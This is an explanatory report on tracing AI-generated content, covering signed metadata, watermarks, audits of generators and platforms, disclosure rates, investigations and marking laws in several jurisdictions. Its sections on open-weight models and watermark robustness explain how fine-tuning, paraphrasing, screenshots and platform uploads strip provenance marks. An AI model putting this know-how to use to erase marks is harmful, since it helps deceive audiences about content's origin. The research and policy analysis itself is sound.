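The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a cross-industry group that maintains the main standard for signed metadata. A C2PA record, often called a Content Credential, contains information about where a file came from, how it was created or edited, and who signed the record. The signer is normally the company whose software made or edited the file. The software computes a hash of the file, then signs the hash and the record with the company's private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the company signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since.

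A valid signature does not occur by chance, so having more possible signers does not make a false match more likely. The checker needs a list of trusted signers to know who owns each key, and a record signed with an unknown key shows only that somebody signed it. A signature also shows where the record came from, but not whether it is complete. For example, Anthropic says that a file can carry Claude's credential because Claude converted it, even though the content came from somewhere else.

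A signed record can be lost because it is attached to the content rather than part of it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists common causes, including uploading, resizing, changing the format and taking a screenshot. A screenshot of an AI-generated image is a new file without a record, as is a screenshot of a photograph taken by a person. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether the content is AI-generated, and OpenAI's checker gives no verdict when it finds nothing. How often records survive on social media depends on how each platform handles them.

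Since May 2026, OpenAI has put both watermarks and signed metadata on its images because, according to its help page, a watermark may last longer but usually provides less context than metadata. The combination is less useful for text, because someone who copies a chatbot's reply into a forum post copies only the words, with no file to hold a signed record.

### When the user runs the model

All the text watermarks described so far are applied by the software that samples the tokens. A company that runs a closed model controls that software. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the weights and chooses the software (*OpenMarkX*, 2025). Google has released its SynthID text watermarking code (Data Phoenix, *Google open sourced its SynthID text watermarking tool*), so a publisher that runs an open model can mark its own output, but anyone running such a model can also skip this step.

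Researchers have therefore tried to put the mark into the model's weights, so that the model produces marked text even when run with ordinary software. *MarkTune* (2025) trains a model to write text that gives a strong signal in a secret test and stays close to a high-quality reference, either human text or the output of a stronger model from the same family. Text from the trained models came close in quality and detectability to text that software marks during generation.

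It is harder to make a watermark survive the changes users routinely make to open models. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested one such watermark, OpenStamp, in Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. The detector still recognised between 85.6% and 94.8% of marked texts after the models were compressed to 8 bits per parameter or had 30% of their connections deleted. After 500 steps of fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, it recognised 28.8% on one model and 11.6% on the other. At a 5% false positive rate, OpenMarkX's own watermark had a detection rate of 70% after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best competing method.

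These are small amounts of training. In *OpenStamp*'s (2026) fine-tuning tests, 2,500 steps came to about 60 million tokens, so 500 steps would be about 12 million. Shi and colleagues used nearly as much to fine-tune Llama 2 on research abstracts. The kind of training matters too. *OpenStamp* cites earlier work in which a watermark stayed strong on general text after instruction training but weakened in replies to instructions, the kind of text a chatbot's users publish.

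Even a weak mark can help with a large collection. Suppose an investigator has 100 posts, each as long as the test texts, from one fine-tuned model that keeps its mark in 11.6% of them. The detector would flag about 12. Shekhar and colleagues found no false positives in 500 texts from each unmarked original, which puts the true rate below about 0.6%, so 100 posts from an unmarked model would be expected to produce at most one match. Twelve matches would be strong evidence that some descendant of the marked model wrote the posts. They would not show which descendant, because every variant starts with its parent's mark. The original developer may also have had nothing to do with the variant.

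As with planted fingerprints, the developer has to add the mark before release, so open models already in circulation will stay unmarked unless their operators choose to mark them.

### Checking several companies' marks

No single tool reads all the marks now in use, and access to the tools varies.

| Mark | Where it appears | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's text watermark | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers |
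| OpenAI's textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; elsewhere if a customer switches it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
| SynthID in media | Images, video and audio from four companies | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| C2PA records | Files from many companies' software, including Claude and ChatGPT | Anyone with a C2PA reader |

The simplest arrangement is for each company to run its own detector, keeping its key and checking only for its own models. An investigator with an anonymous article must then ask every company to check it, which means sharing text that may be evidence in a confidential case. Each company also sets its own threshold, so the chance that at least one of them reports a false match is unknown unless they all publish their false-match rates.

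A shared registry could solve that problem. One body would hold the keys, or pass queries to the companies that do, and set a single detection threshold based on the number of keys tested. This would take little computing, since a green-list check of a 200-token text against 1,000 keys requires about 200,000 hash calculations. Security is harder because anyone who stole the keys could forge any company's mark. A registry that only forwarded queries would avoid that risk but would depend on every company staying online and answering honestly.

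Under a common standard, providers would use one method with separate keys, or a single public format like C2PA's. In a study of marking techniques for text, the European Commission (2026) uses five criteria. One is "interoperability", meaning how feasible it is to build one detector that works for any provider and any technology. Another is how hard a mark is to learn and forge. Text marks are still far from interoperable, since Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text and OpenAI uses textGrain. Marks on media are closer, since four companies' marks can be read in one place, and OpenAI says it wants to support checking across platforms.

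A shared detector is more useful for attribution if it reports which key matched. If it reports only that some participating company's model was involved, the investigator learns that AI made the content but must identify the lab by other means. If no key matches, the candidates include every unmarked model, and the investigator must again rely on likelihoods, classifiers and other natural evidence.

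## What audits and real investigations show

A mark helps an investigator only if the generator adds it, the platform leaves it in place and somebody can read it. Since 2025, outside researchers have tested each of these steps on systems in everyday use and found much worse results than the detection rates companies publish for their marks.

### Which generators mark their images

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, audited 50 image generators. Ten belonged to companies that run their own models, ten were on Hugging Face, and thirty were apps and websites that came up in ordinary searches. They saved at least two images from each system, one of a PhD student and one fake photograph, usually of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. They checked the images for metadata, C2PA records and the invisible watermarks that have public detectors.

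Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) marked their images in a machine-readable way. Twelve used metadata, which anyone can delete, and eight used an invisible watermark; Google's Gemini used both. Nine systems put a visible label on the image, but five of those let users avoid it, for example by paying.

Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images, compared with two of the ten systems on Hugging Face. Marks also tended to disappear when one company built a product on another's model. When these products did mark images, the marks either differed from the model developer's or didn't mention the underlying model. Canva's image tool, for instance, used a Leonardo.Ai model and attached Canva's own metadata. An investigator who reads such a mark can identify the app but not the model. Nearly all the apps that named their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs,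 so those two developers are a reasonable first guess for an unmarked image from an app.

The audit could have missed watermarks that only the company can read, and it took place more than a year before EU law required marking. A newer test suggests that reading the marks is still difficult. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with large audiences, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Seven companies appeared to have none. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every image made by its own company's tool.

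No comparable outside test covers text watermarks. *Watermarks Without Verification*, a 2026 paper, points out that EU law requires marks on AI-generated text but does not require an independent audit of whether they work, so outsiders have to rely largely on the companies' own figures.

### What platforms do with the marks

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a C2PA record naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

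In a larger test the same month, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved.

In the most recent test, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026, uploaded them to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

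| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |

Instagram may have improved a great deal in six months, but the two tests used different tools and the second was very small. Indicator also found that the result depended on which device it used to upload a file. Neither figure reliably estimates how often Instagram labels AI content in general.

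Platforms also look for different signals. The files from OpenAI carried ordinary metadata, a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark, and OpenAI's own checker recognised them. Instagram and X labelled all of them, while TikTok and YouTube labelled none. IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, gives a similar example from the March test. Meta AI records an image's origin in an IPTC field. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, so IPTC concludes that those three don't check the field.

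For tracing content to its source, what remains in the file after upload matters more than the label. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers can read. Only three of the ten tools (Gemini, OpenAI's and Runway) had embedded signals of that kind, and they produced five of the 17 files. Someone who found the other 12 on social media would usually have to rely on a visible logo or natural fingerprints to trace them.

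These uploads were an easy test because nobody had tried to remove the marks. To see what happens with other people's posts, the researchers collected 10,722 from the same four platforms by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and some AI-related terms. Three of them examined a random 500 by eye and classified 75 as deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic content that a viewer could take for genuine.

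Of the 43 deepfakes found through searches on news and political topics, 14 (33%) carried an AI label. With so few posts, the true rate for such searches could be between about 20% and 48%. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged unclear or genuine carried a platform's AI label.

Labels and logos seldom identified the generator. Of 141 posts that the researchers judged to be AI-generated or computer-rendered, 31 had a visible notice in the picture, and 14 of those had only a small Gemini logo in the corner. A genuine Gemini logo is good evidence of the source, but anyone can crop the logo out or paste it onto another image.

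### How often authors and campaigns disclose AI use

Tracing would be unnecessary if authors stated which model helped write their text, but researchers who have checked scientific papers find that authors seldom mention AI at all.

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten cancer journals between 2021 and 2024. It flagged 40 of the 18,467 submitted before ChatGPT existed, a false positive rate of 0.22%. In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959, or 23%, and at the earlier rate only about 26 of these would be false positives. This is strong evidence of AI text, but the detector could not distinguish abstracts that a model had written from those it had only translated or polished.

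Radvand and colleagues cite a later count of 7,177 submitted manuscripts, in which 36% of abstracts contained some AI-generated text and 9% of papers disclosed AI use. At least three-quarters of the papers with AI text in their abstracts therefore did not disclose AI use.

Published papers disclose even less about AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI use. Of the 5,114 journals they studied, 70% had an AI policy, which usually required disclosure, but AI use grew just as fast in those journals as in the others. Many of the 75,000 papers may have been written without AI, so the rate among papers suspected of AI use is a fairer measure. It was about one in 40, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of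 papers declare AI*. The overall disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025.

Political campaigns disclose more often, though the proportion seems to be falling. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had found 33 ads made at least partly with AI, and 48% of them carried a disclaimer. By October it had found 220, on which sponsors had spent at least $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the videos had no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

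According to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the project finds these ads by following news coverage, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. It acknowledges that this method undercounts them. The ads it misses are likely to be convincing ones with no disclaimer, so the true share without disclosure may be higher than 70%. But journalists write about controversial deepfakes more than about routine uses of AI, which could push the measured share up.

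A disclaimer that an ad contains AI content doesn't name the model, and disclosure laws may not require it to. OPB (2026) reports that Oregon's Secretary of State is investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who ran for Congress, broke a state law by posting AI videos without disclosure. To show a violation, the state has to prove that he used AI, but not which tool he used.

### How investigators traced influence operations

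Investigators of covert propaganda want to know which model generated it, and in the best-known cases they identified the model from account records or the operators' mistakes.

OpenAI's May 2024 threat report described five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. OpenAI could connect them to its models because it controlled the accounts. In August 2024, after Microsoft published information about an Iranian operation, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had written articles and comments for it. Google's threat analysts took a similar approach in a January 2025 report, examining how state-backed groups they already tracked had used Gemini.

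An AI company's account records are much stronger evidence than a classifier's answer. They can show the exact model version, the prompt, the time and the account, and a long passage that matches a stored reply word for word is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But outsiders can't check the records, and each company can report only on its own models. An operation that runs open-weight models on its own computers will not appear in any company's records.

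Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, reported in May 2024 that CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of websites that pose as news outlets, used language models to rewrite articles from real media. Some of the published articles still contained the operator's instructions to the model, including a request for a conservative slant. In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3.

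An instruction left in published text proves that somebody used a language model, but it rarely shows which one. OpenAI noted in its May 2024 report that one operation had published refusals from OpenAI's models. A company's name in a refusal is weak evidence by itself, because some models trained on OpenAI's output produce text that wrongly identifies them as OpenAI's.

None of the published findings in these cases rested on writing style alone. The cases are too few to give a success rate, and companies choose which investigations to publish. The cases also predate the late-2026 chatbots that can usually name the lab behind a text by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A provider could now use such a chatbot to decide which suspicious posts to look up in its records. Chatbots would help less with an operation like CopyCop, since they are unreliable on models from smaller labs and could hardly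 tell one modified version of Llama from another.

According to *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (The Star, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the agency's fact-checkers often use tools that look for hidden watermarks and other digital clues. Because these tools sometimes make errors, the fact-checkers also use other evidence, such as open-source data.

### Accusations against a prizewinner and a student

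In the dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which ended in the winner's favour, Granta's only evidence was the finished text and Claude's opinion of it. Critics suspected several of the prize's winners of using AI, and Indicator warned at the time that relying on AI detectors for such claims was "dicey".

Chatbots have become better since 2025 at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of prose. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, was right 75% of the time. The best models of late 2026 were right 93% to 94% of the time.

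Even a very accurate detector can accuse innocent writers if a competition checks every entry. In the same study, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged about 0.01% of older human documents but 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written. In competitions with 5,000 human-written stories each, the lower rate would produce an average of one false accusation every two competitions, and the higher rate 25 per competition.

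If critics picked out a story because it sounded like AI, checking it with a detector that reacts to the same features adds less evidence than the detector's error rate suggests. Radvand and colleagues note that organisations including the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, and the Authors Guild, which represents US writers, cautioned against treating opaque detection methods as conclusive.

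Chatbots are also much worse at judging some kinds of content than others, and they seldom warn users of this. The Decoder reports that when the media-rating company NewsGuard showed chatbots fake videos made with Sora, ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of them. ChatGPT disclosed its inability to detect AI content in only 2.5% of NewsGuard's tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

A New York court annulled a university's misconduct finding against a student and ordered the university to clear the student's record. The case involved a 100% score from Turnitin, which means its software estimated that AI wrote the whole text, not that the student was certainly guilty. According to Radvand and colleagues, the court ruled as it did because the university had failed to consider contrary evidence or give the student a meaningful chance to respond. The ruling therefore does not rule out detector scores as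 evidence, but a university that relies on one must also consider the student's response.

Some universities have gone further and switched off Turnitin's AI detector. Vanderbilt University did so because it could not see how the tool worked, and Johns Hopkins and the University of Pittsburgh because of false positives. In a 2023 study cited by Radvand and colleagues, detectors wrongly labelled between 48% and 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Evanko and Di Natale found a much lower error rate, which suggests that newer detectors are better, but they tested scientific manuscripts, not student essays.

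Both disputes were about whether the writer had used AI at all, so naming a model would not have settled them. A closed-set classifier could make a false accusation sound more precise by naming a model for a human-written text. The name is useful only if it leads to evidence that doesn't depend on style, such as a watermark or an account record. The accused writer could respond to that evidence with drafts and notes.

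## What the law requires of developers, platforms and publishers

Since 2024, the EU, California, China, India and South Korea have all adopted rules on marking AI-generated content. Their main purpose is to tell people that AI made the content. Only California's rules require developers to record which version of an AI system made it, and only for images, video and audio.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

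Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if people use the system's output in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains these definitions.

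Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The Act's preamble excludes tools that mainly help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, so a spelling checker doesn't have to mark the essays it corrects.

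The company whose name is on the product has this duty. If an app company builds an image tool on another developer's model, the app company is the tool's provider and must make sure the tool's images carry a mark. The mark only has to show that AI was involved, so a mark like Canva's, which names only the app, can meet this part of the law.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose two kinds of AI-generated or manipulated content, at the latest when people first see or hear it. The first is deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. If a deepfake is part of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The second is text that the deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest.

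Under a broad exemption to the text rule, a publisher need not disclose AI use if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. This exempts a newspaper whose editors check AI-drafted articles, but not a site that posts automatic news summaries unread. Munch (2026) writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify. Scientific authors who check their own papers would probably qualify too, whatever their journals require. The rule would hardly apply to a short story, so it would not have settled the Commonwealth prize dispute.

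The exemption covers the publisher but not the chatbot's developer, which must still mark the text. A newspaper article can therefore carry a watermark showing AI involvement that the newspaper had no duty to mention.

### What began on 2 December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, gave providers more time to start marking the output of older systems. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December, while newer ones had to comply from August (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The extension did not apply to deployers. If Anthropic still offers older models in the EU that its help page left out of its marking, such as Opus 4.5, the duty now covers their output too.

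According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the rules do not require marks or labels on content made available before 2 August 2026, so a missing mark on an older file is not evidence of a breach.

Providers that don't mark their output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. Smaller companies and EU institutions face lower fines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

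The European Commission has also written guidelines on interpreting Article 50. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (July 2026) specified that they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. By 5 November, the Commission's website described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

### Two layers of marking

Article 50 does not prescribe a technique, so six independent experts, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has judged it adequate. Following it is therefore an accepted way for companies to show that they comply with the law.

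Providers that sign the Code must normally add both an imperceptible watermark and signed metadata to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs and Word documents. The metadata records that AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description.

The Code requires only a watermark for text that people copy from a chat window, and no mark for text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. This exempts many social media comments. OpenAI's detection rates showed that text just above the threshold is not easy to check either.

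The Code requires the metadata to record whether AI was involved. It encourages signatories to add the names of the system and its provider and the time of creation. The model's identifier and version number, which attribution needs most, are optional. Even the minimum record can point to a company through its signature.

Signatories must also make their marks robust to ordinary changes such as compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation, as far as technically feasible. They must measure error rates, including on content their own systems did not produce, but the Code sets no maximum. They must give regulators their compliance documents on request but need not publish them.

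### Detectors and optional records

Under the Code, providers must offer a free detector that shows whether their own system generated or manipulated a piece of content. A positive result therefore identifies the provider even if the mark contains only "AI". Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users when their detector is expensive to run, but regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must get free access with no volume limit. Google has signed the Code, but its public SynthID site bans automated bulk checks, so Google would need to give these groups another way to run them.

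Signatories may restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this. Detectors must delete submitted content immediately after checking it, which reduces the risk for an investigator who has to upload confidential evidence.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to check content against several companies' marks. They can adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detectors, build a shared detector, add a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use, or propose another solution that works equally well. The signpost is the most useful of these for attribution because it would narrow a long list of possible providers before the investigator ran any detector.

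The Code leaves a company's own records optional, although they were the strongest evidence in several known investigations. Signatories may log their outputs or store "fingerprints", which are condensed descriptions that let the company look up each output later, but neither is enough on its own to comply. These fingerprints are unrelated to the natural fingerprints that classifiers learn. Any such record must cover only outputs, give users control over what the company keeps, and be kept only for a limited time. The Code does not include a general commitment to keep prompts.

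Forensic detection, which covers classifiers and other methods that need no mark, is also optional. Bontcheva and colleagues judged it not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

### Open-weight models

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from most of its rules, but not from Article 50. Someone who builds a chatbot on an open-weight model and offers it in the EU under their own name must mark its output, just as OpenAI and Google must.

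However, Article 50(2) applies to systems, and model weights are only one part of a system. The Commission's guidance on signing the Code describes developers of generative models as "not directly bound" by the marking obligation. A lab that publishes only weights therefore appears to have no duty under Article 50(2) to mark output the model generates on other people's computers.

The Code encourages model developers to build a watermark into their models, so that companies using them can comply more easily. But Shekhar and colleagues found that modest fine-tuning can remove most of such a watermark's detectability. Signatories must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, though for models and systems with open-source licences, a notice in the documentation is enough.

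A person who runs a model at home purely for fun is not a deployer and so has no duty to label deepfakes. A professional propaganda operation aimed at EU readers would be a deployer, but it is unlikely to label them.

### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, last updated on 18 November, contains 266 organisations. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section, as did Black Forest Labs, whose image models many third-party apps use.

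DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are not on the list, and neither are xAI and Midjourney. The labs whose models are hardest to tell from Claude or GPT have therefore made no commitment under the Code to provide a detector. All seven companies must still obey Article 50 if they offer generative systems in the EU. The Commission warns that companies outside the Code may have to compare their measures with it and answer more requests for information.

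Platforms have few duties of their own under these rules. The Code encourages but does not require signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata marks.

### Developers in California

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect, and extended the California act to platforms, sites that host models, and camera makers.

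Developers whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users must give users the option of a visible label on images, video and audio. They must also include a hidden disclosure in all such content, and make it permanent or extremely difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. The hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the tool, and the date and time of creation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of the amending bill. The 2024 act also requires the system's version number.

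This is the most specific naming rule in this section, but it applies to the system and not necessarily to the model inside it. An operator could replace an app's underlying model without changing the app's name or version number.

Developers must also provide a free tool that checks whether their system created or altered an image, video or audio file. Neither the tool nor the hidden disclosure has to cover text, so California does not require chatbot developers to watermark text replies.

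A developer that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the hidden disclosure working. Under the 2024 act, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the disclosure. Revoking the licence for an open-weight model would make further use unlawful but would not delete the licensee's copy.

### California's platforms, model hosts and cameras

From 1 January 2027, California's rules will also apply to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. They must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA records are the obvious example, but a company's private watermark may not qualify. They must show users whether such data exists, name the AI system or camera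 that made the content, where this applies, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible. To comply, the platforms that The Washington Post tested in 2025 may have to change how they process uploads.

An earlier draft would have required platforms to display the AI system's version number as well as its name. The final law requires only the name on the label, although users may find the version in the underlying data. The legislature also dropped a ban on software designed mainly to remove hidden disclosures.

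From the same date, sites that offer model weights or source code for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that does not place the disclosures required under the act in its output. This could affect Hugging Face and similar sites, but its scope is uncertain. The disclosure rules apply to developers with more than a million monthly users, and the amendment doesn't make clear whether sites must also stop offering systems from smaller developers. The word "knowingly" also limits the duty, because the law does not require sites to test every model they host. The disclosure rules do not cover models that generate only text.

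Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028 must by default embed in the content they capture a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device, and the date and time. This applies only as far as it is technically feasible and compatible with established standards. The records can support a claim that a photograph is genuine, but they don't identify the model that generated an AI image.

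Violations carry a civil penalty of $5,000 each, and every day counts as a new violation for developers, large platforms and device makers. A violation lasting a year would cost $1.825 million, far below the maximum EU fine. The daily rule does not list sites that host models. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can bring cases.

### China, India and South Korea

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Services whose output could mislead the public must add a visible or audible label to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, containing the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms have to check uploads for that metadata and label posts as AI-generated if they find it. Otherwise, they label a post as possibly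 AI-generated if the uploader declares AI use, or as suspected AI content if they detect other traces. If a user asks, a provider may supply content without the visible label, but it must log the recipient and keep the log for at least six months. That log could help an investigator identify both the service and the user.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective 20 February. The new rules cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but not text alone. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier that points to the service used. The identifier doesn't have to name the model. Services may not let users remove the label or the metadata. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical tools to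 check the answers, and label synthetic content.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer generative AI products must tell users in advance that the product uses AI and must indicate that its output is AI-generated. They must give a clear notice or label for sound, images and video that people could mistake for reality, with more flexibility for artistic works. These duties apply to AI businesses, not to somebody who uses a chatbot and posts the result. Failing to give the advance notice can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

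### The duties side by side

| Rules | Who must mark | Who must preserve marks | Who must detect | Who must tell the audience | Media | Must the mark name the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers of generative systems | No separate duty | Providers must make output detectable | Deployers | Marking: audio, images, video, text. Disclosure: deepfakes and some public-interest text | No, only "AI" |
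| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatory providers | Signatory providers, for metadata on content their systems process | Signatory providers, with a free detector | Signatory deployers | Same as Article 50, except that text under 200 tokens needs no watermark | No; naming the system is encouraged, the model version optional |
| California | Developers with over 1 million monthly users; device makers from 2028 | Large platforms from 2027 | Developers, with a free tool; large platforms from 2027 | Large platforms from 2027; developers must offer users a visible label | Images, video, audio | Yes: provider, system and version |
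| China | AI services | Nobody may maliciously remove or alter labels | Platforms | AI services, platforms and users who post AI content | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Provider's name or code |
| India | Services that create synthetic media | Those services and platforms | Large social media platforms | Services and large platforms | Realistic audio, images, video | An identifier for the service, where feasible |
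| South Korea | AI businesses | No separate duty | No separate duty | AI businesses | Generative AI output, with clearer notice for realistic sound, images and video | No, only "AI" |

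## Arguments over who should carry the duty

Lawmakers disagree about who should have to disclose that AI made something. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 bills and laws from the US and the EU, from 2022 to the start of 2025. Of these, 26 put the duty on people who use AI tools and 14 on companies that provide the models. Five of the seven that had become law put it on users. California, China and India have since given platforms duties too. The choice matters for tracing because a regulator can enforce some of these duties only if it knows which model made the content.

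### Developers

One argument for putting the duty on developers is that they can meet it more easily than users can. A company that runs its own model can mark every reply by changing its sampling software once, whereas a duty on users has to reach everybody who publishes a reply. Developers also hold the watermark keys and the account records, and other companies can use their marks. The AI Act's preamble, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes at length, notes that marking at the model level makes it easier for companies that build products on the model to comply. OpenAI tells its business customers that they can carry its marks forward without further investment.

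Watermarking also seems to do little harm to the text. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the published version of SynthID-Text, the method Anthropic adapted for Claude, on two open-weight models. An AI judge compared marked and unmarked answers to about 500 questions per model. It scored the marked answers at 50.1% and 51.5%, where 50% means no preference. On programming problems, the watermark made no measurable difference to one model and lowered the other's rate of correct solutions by three percentage points.

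Detection was the weak point. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages and fewer than 60% of 400-token ones, and it barely beat chance on code. OpenAI's own method did about twice as well at 200 tokens, but Rijo reports that its detection rate dropped to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed.

Companies have long worried that they will lose customers if they mark their text and their competitors don't. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a reportedly 99.9% effective text watermark ready for about a year. According to extracts in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), employees wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to keep users.

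The software developer Simon Willison quotes the survey results behind that hesitation (Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*). In April 2023, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. But in OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% thought cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that watermarking was a competitive handicap and also ineffective, since a determined cheat could switch to a model without it.

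OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it said that anyone could get round the watermark by having another model reword the text. It also feared that watermarks could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers, and that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false matches across a large volume of text.

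The survey is limited evidence of what customers would do, because respondents were predicting their own behaviour and "less" could mean slightly less. A real test came in August 2026, when Anthropic announced its watermark. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* describes reports of cancelled subscriptions, including one from a software engineer outside the EU who saw no reason to have their paid work marked. Within a week, more than 10,000 people had starred a GitHub tool that claimed to remove the watermark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Neither the reports nor the stars show how many customers Anthropic lost.

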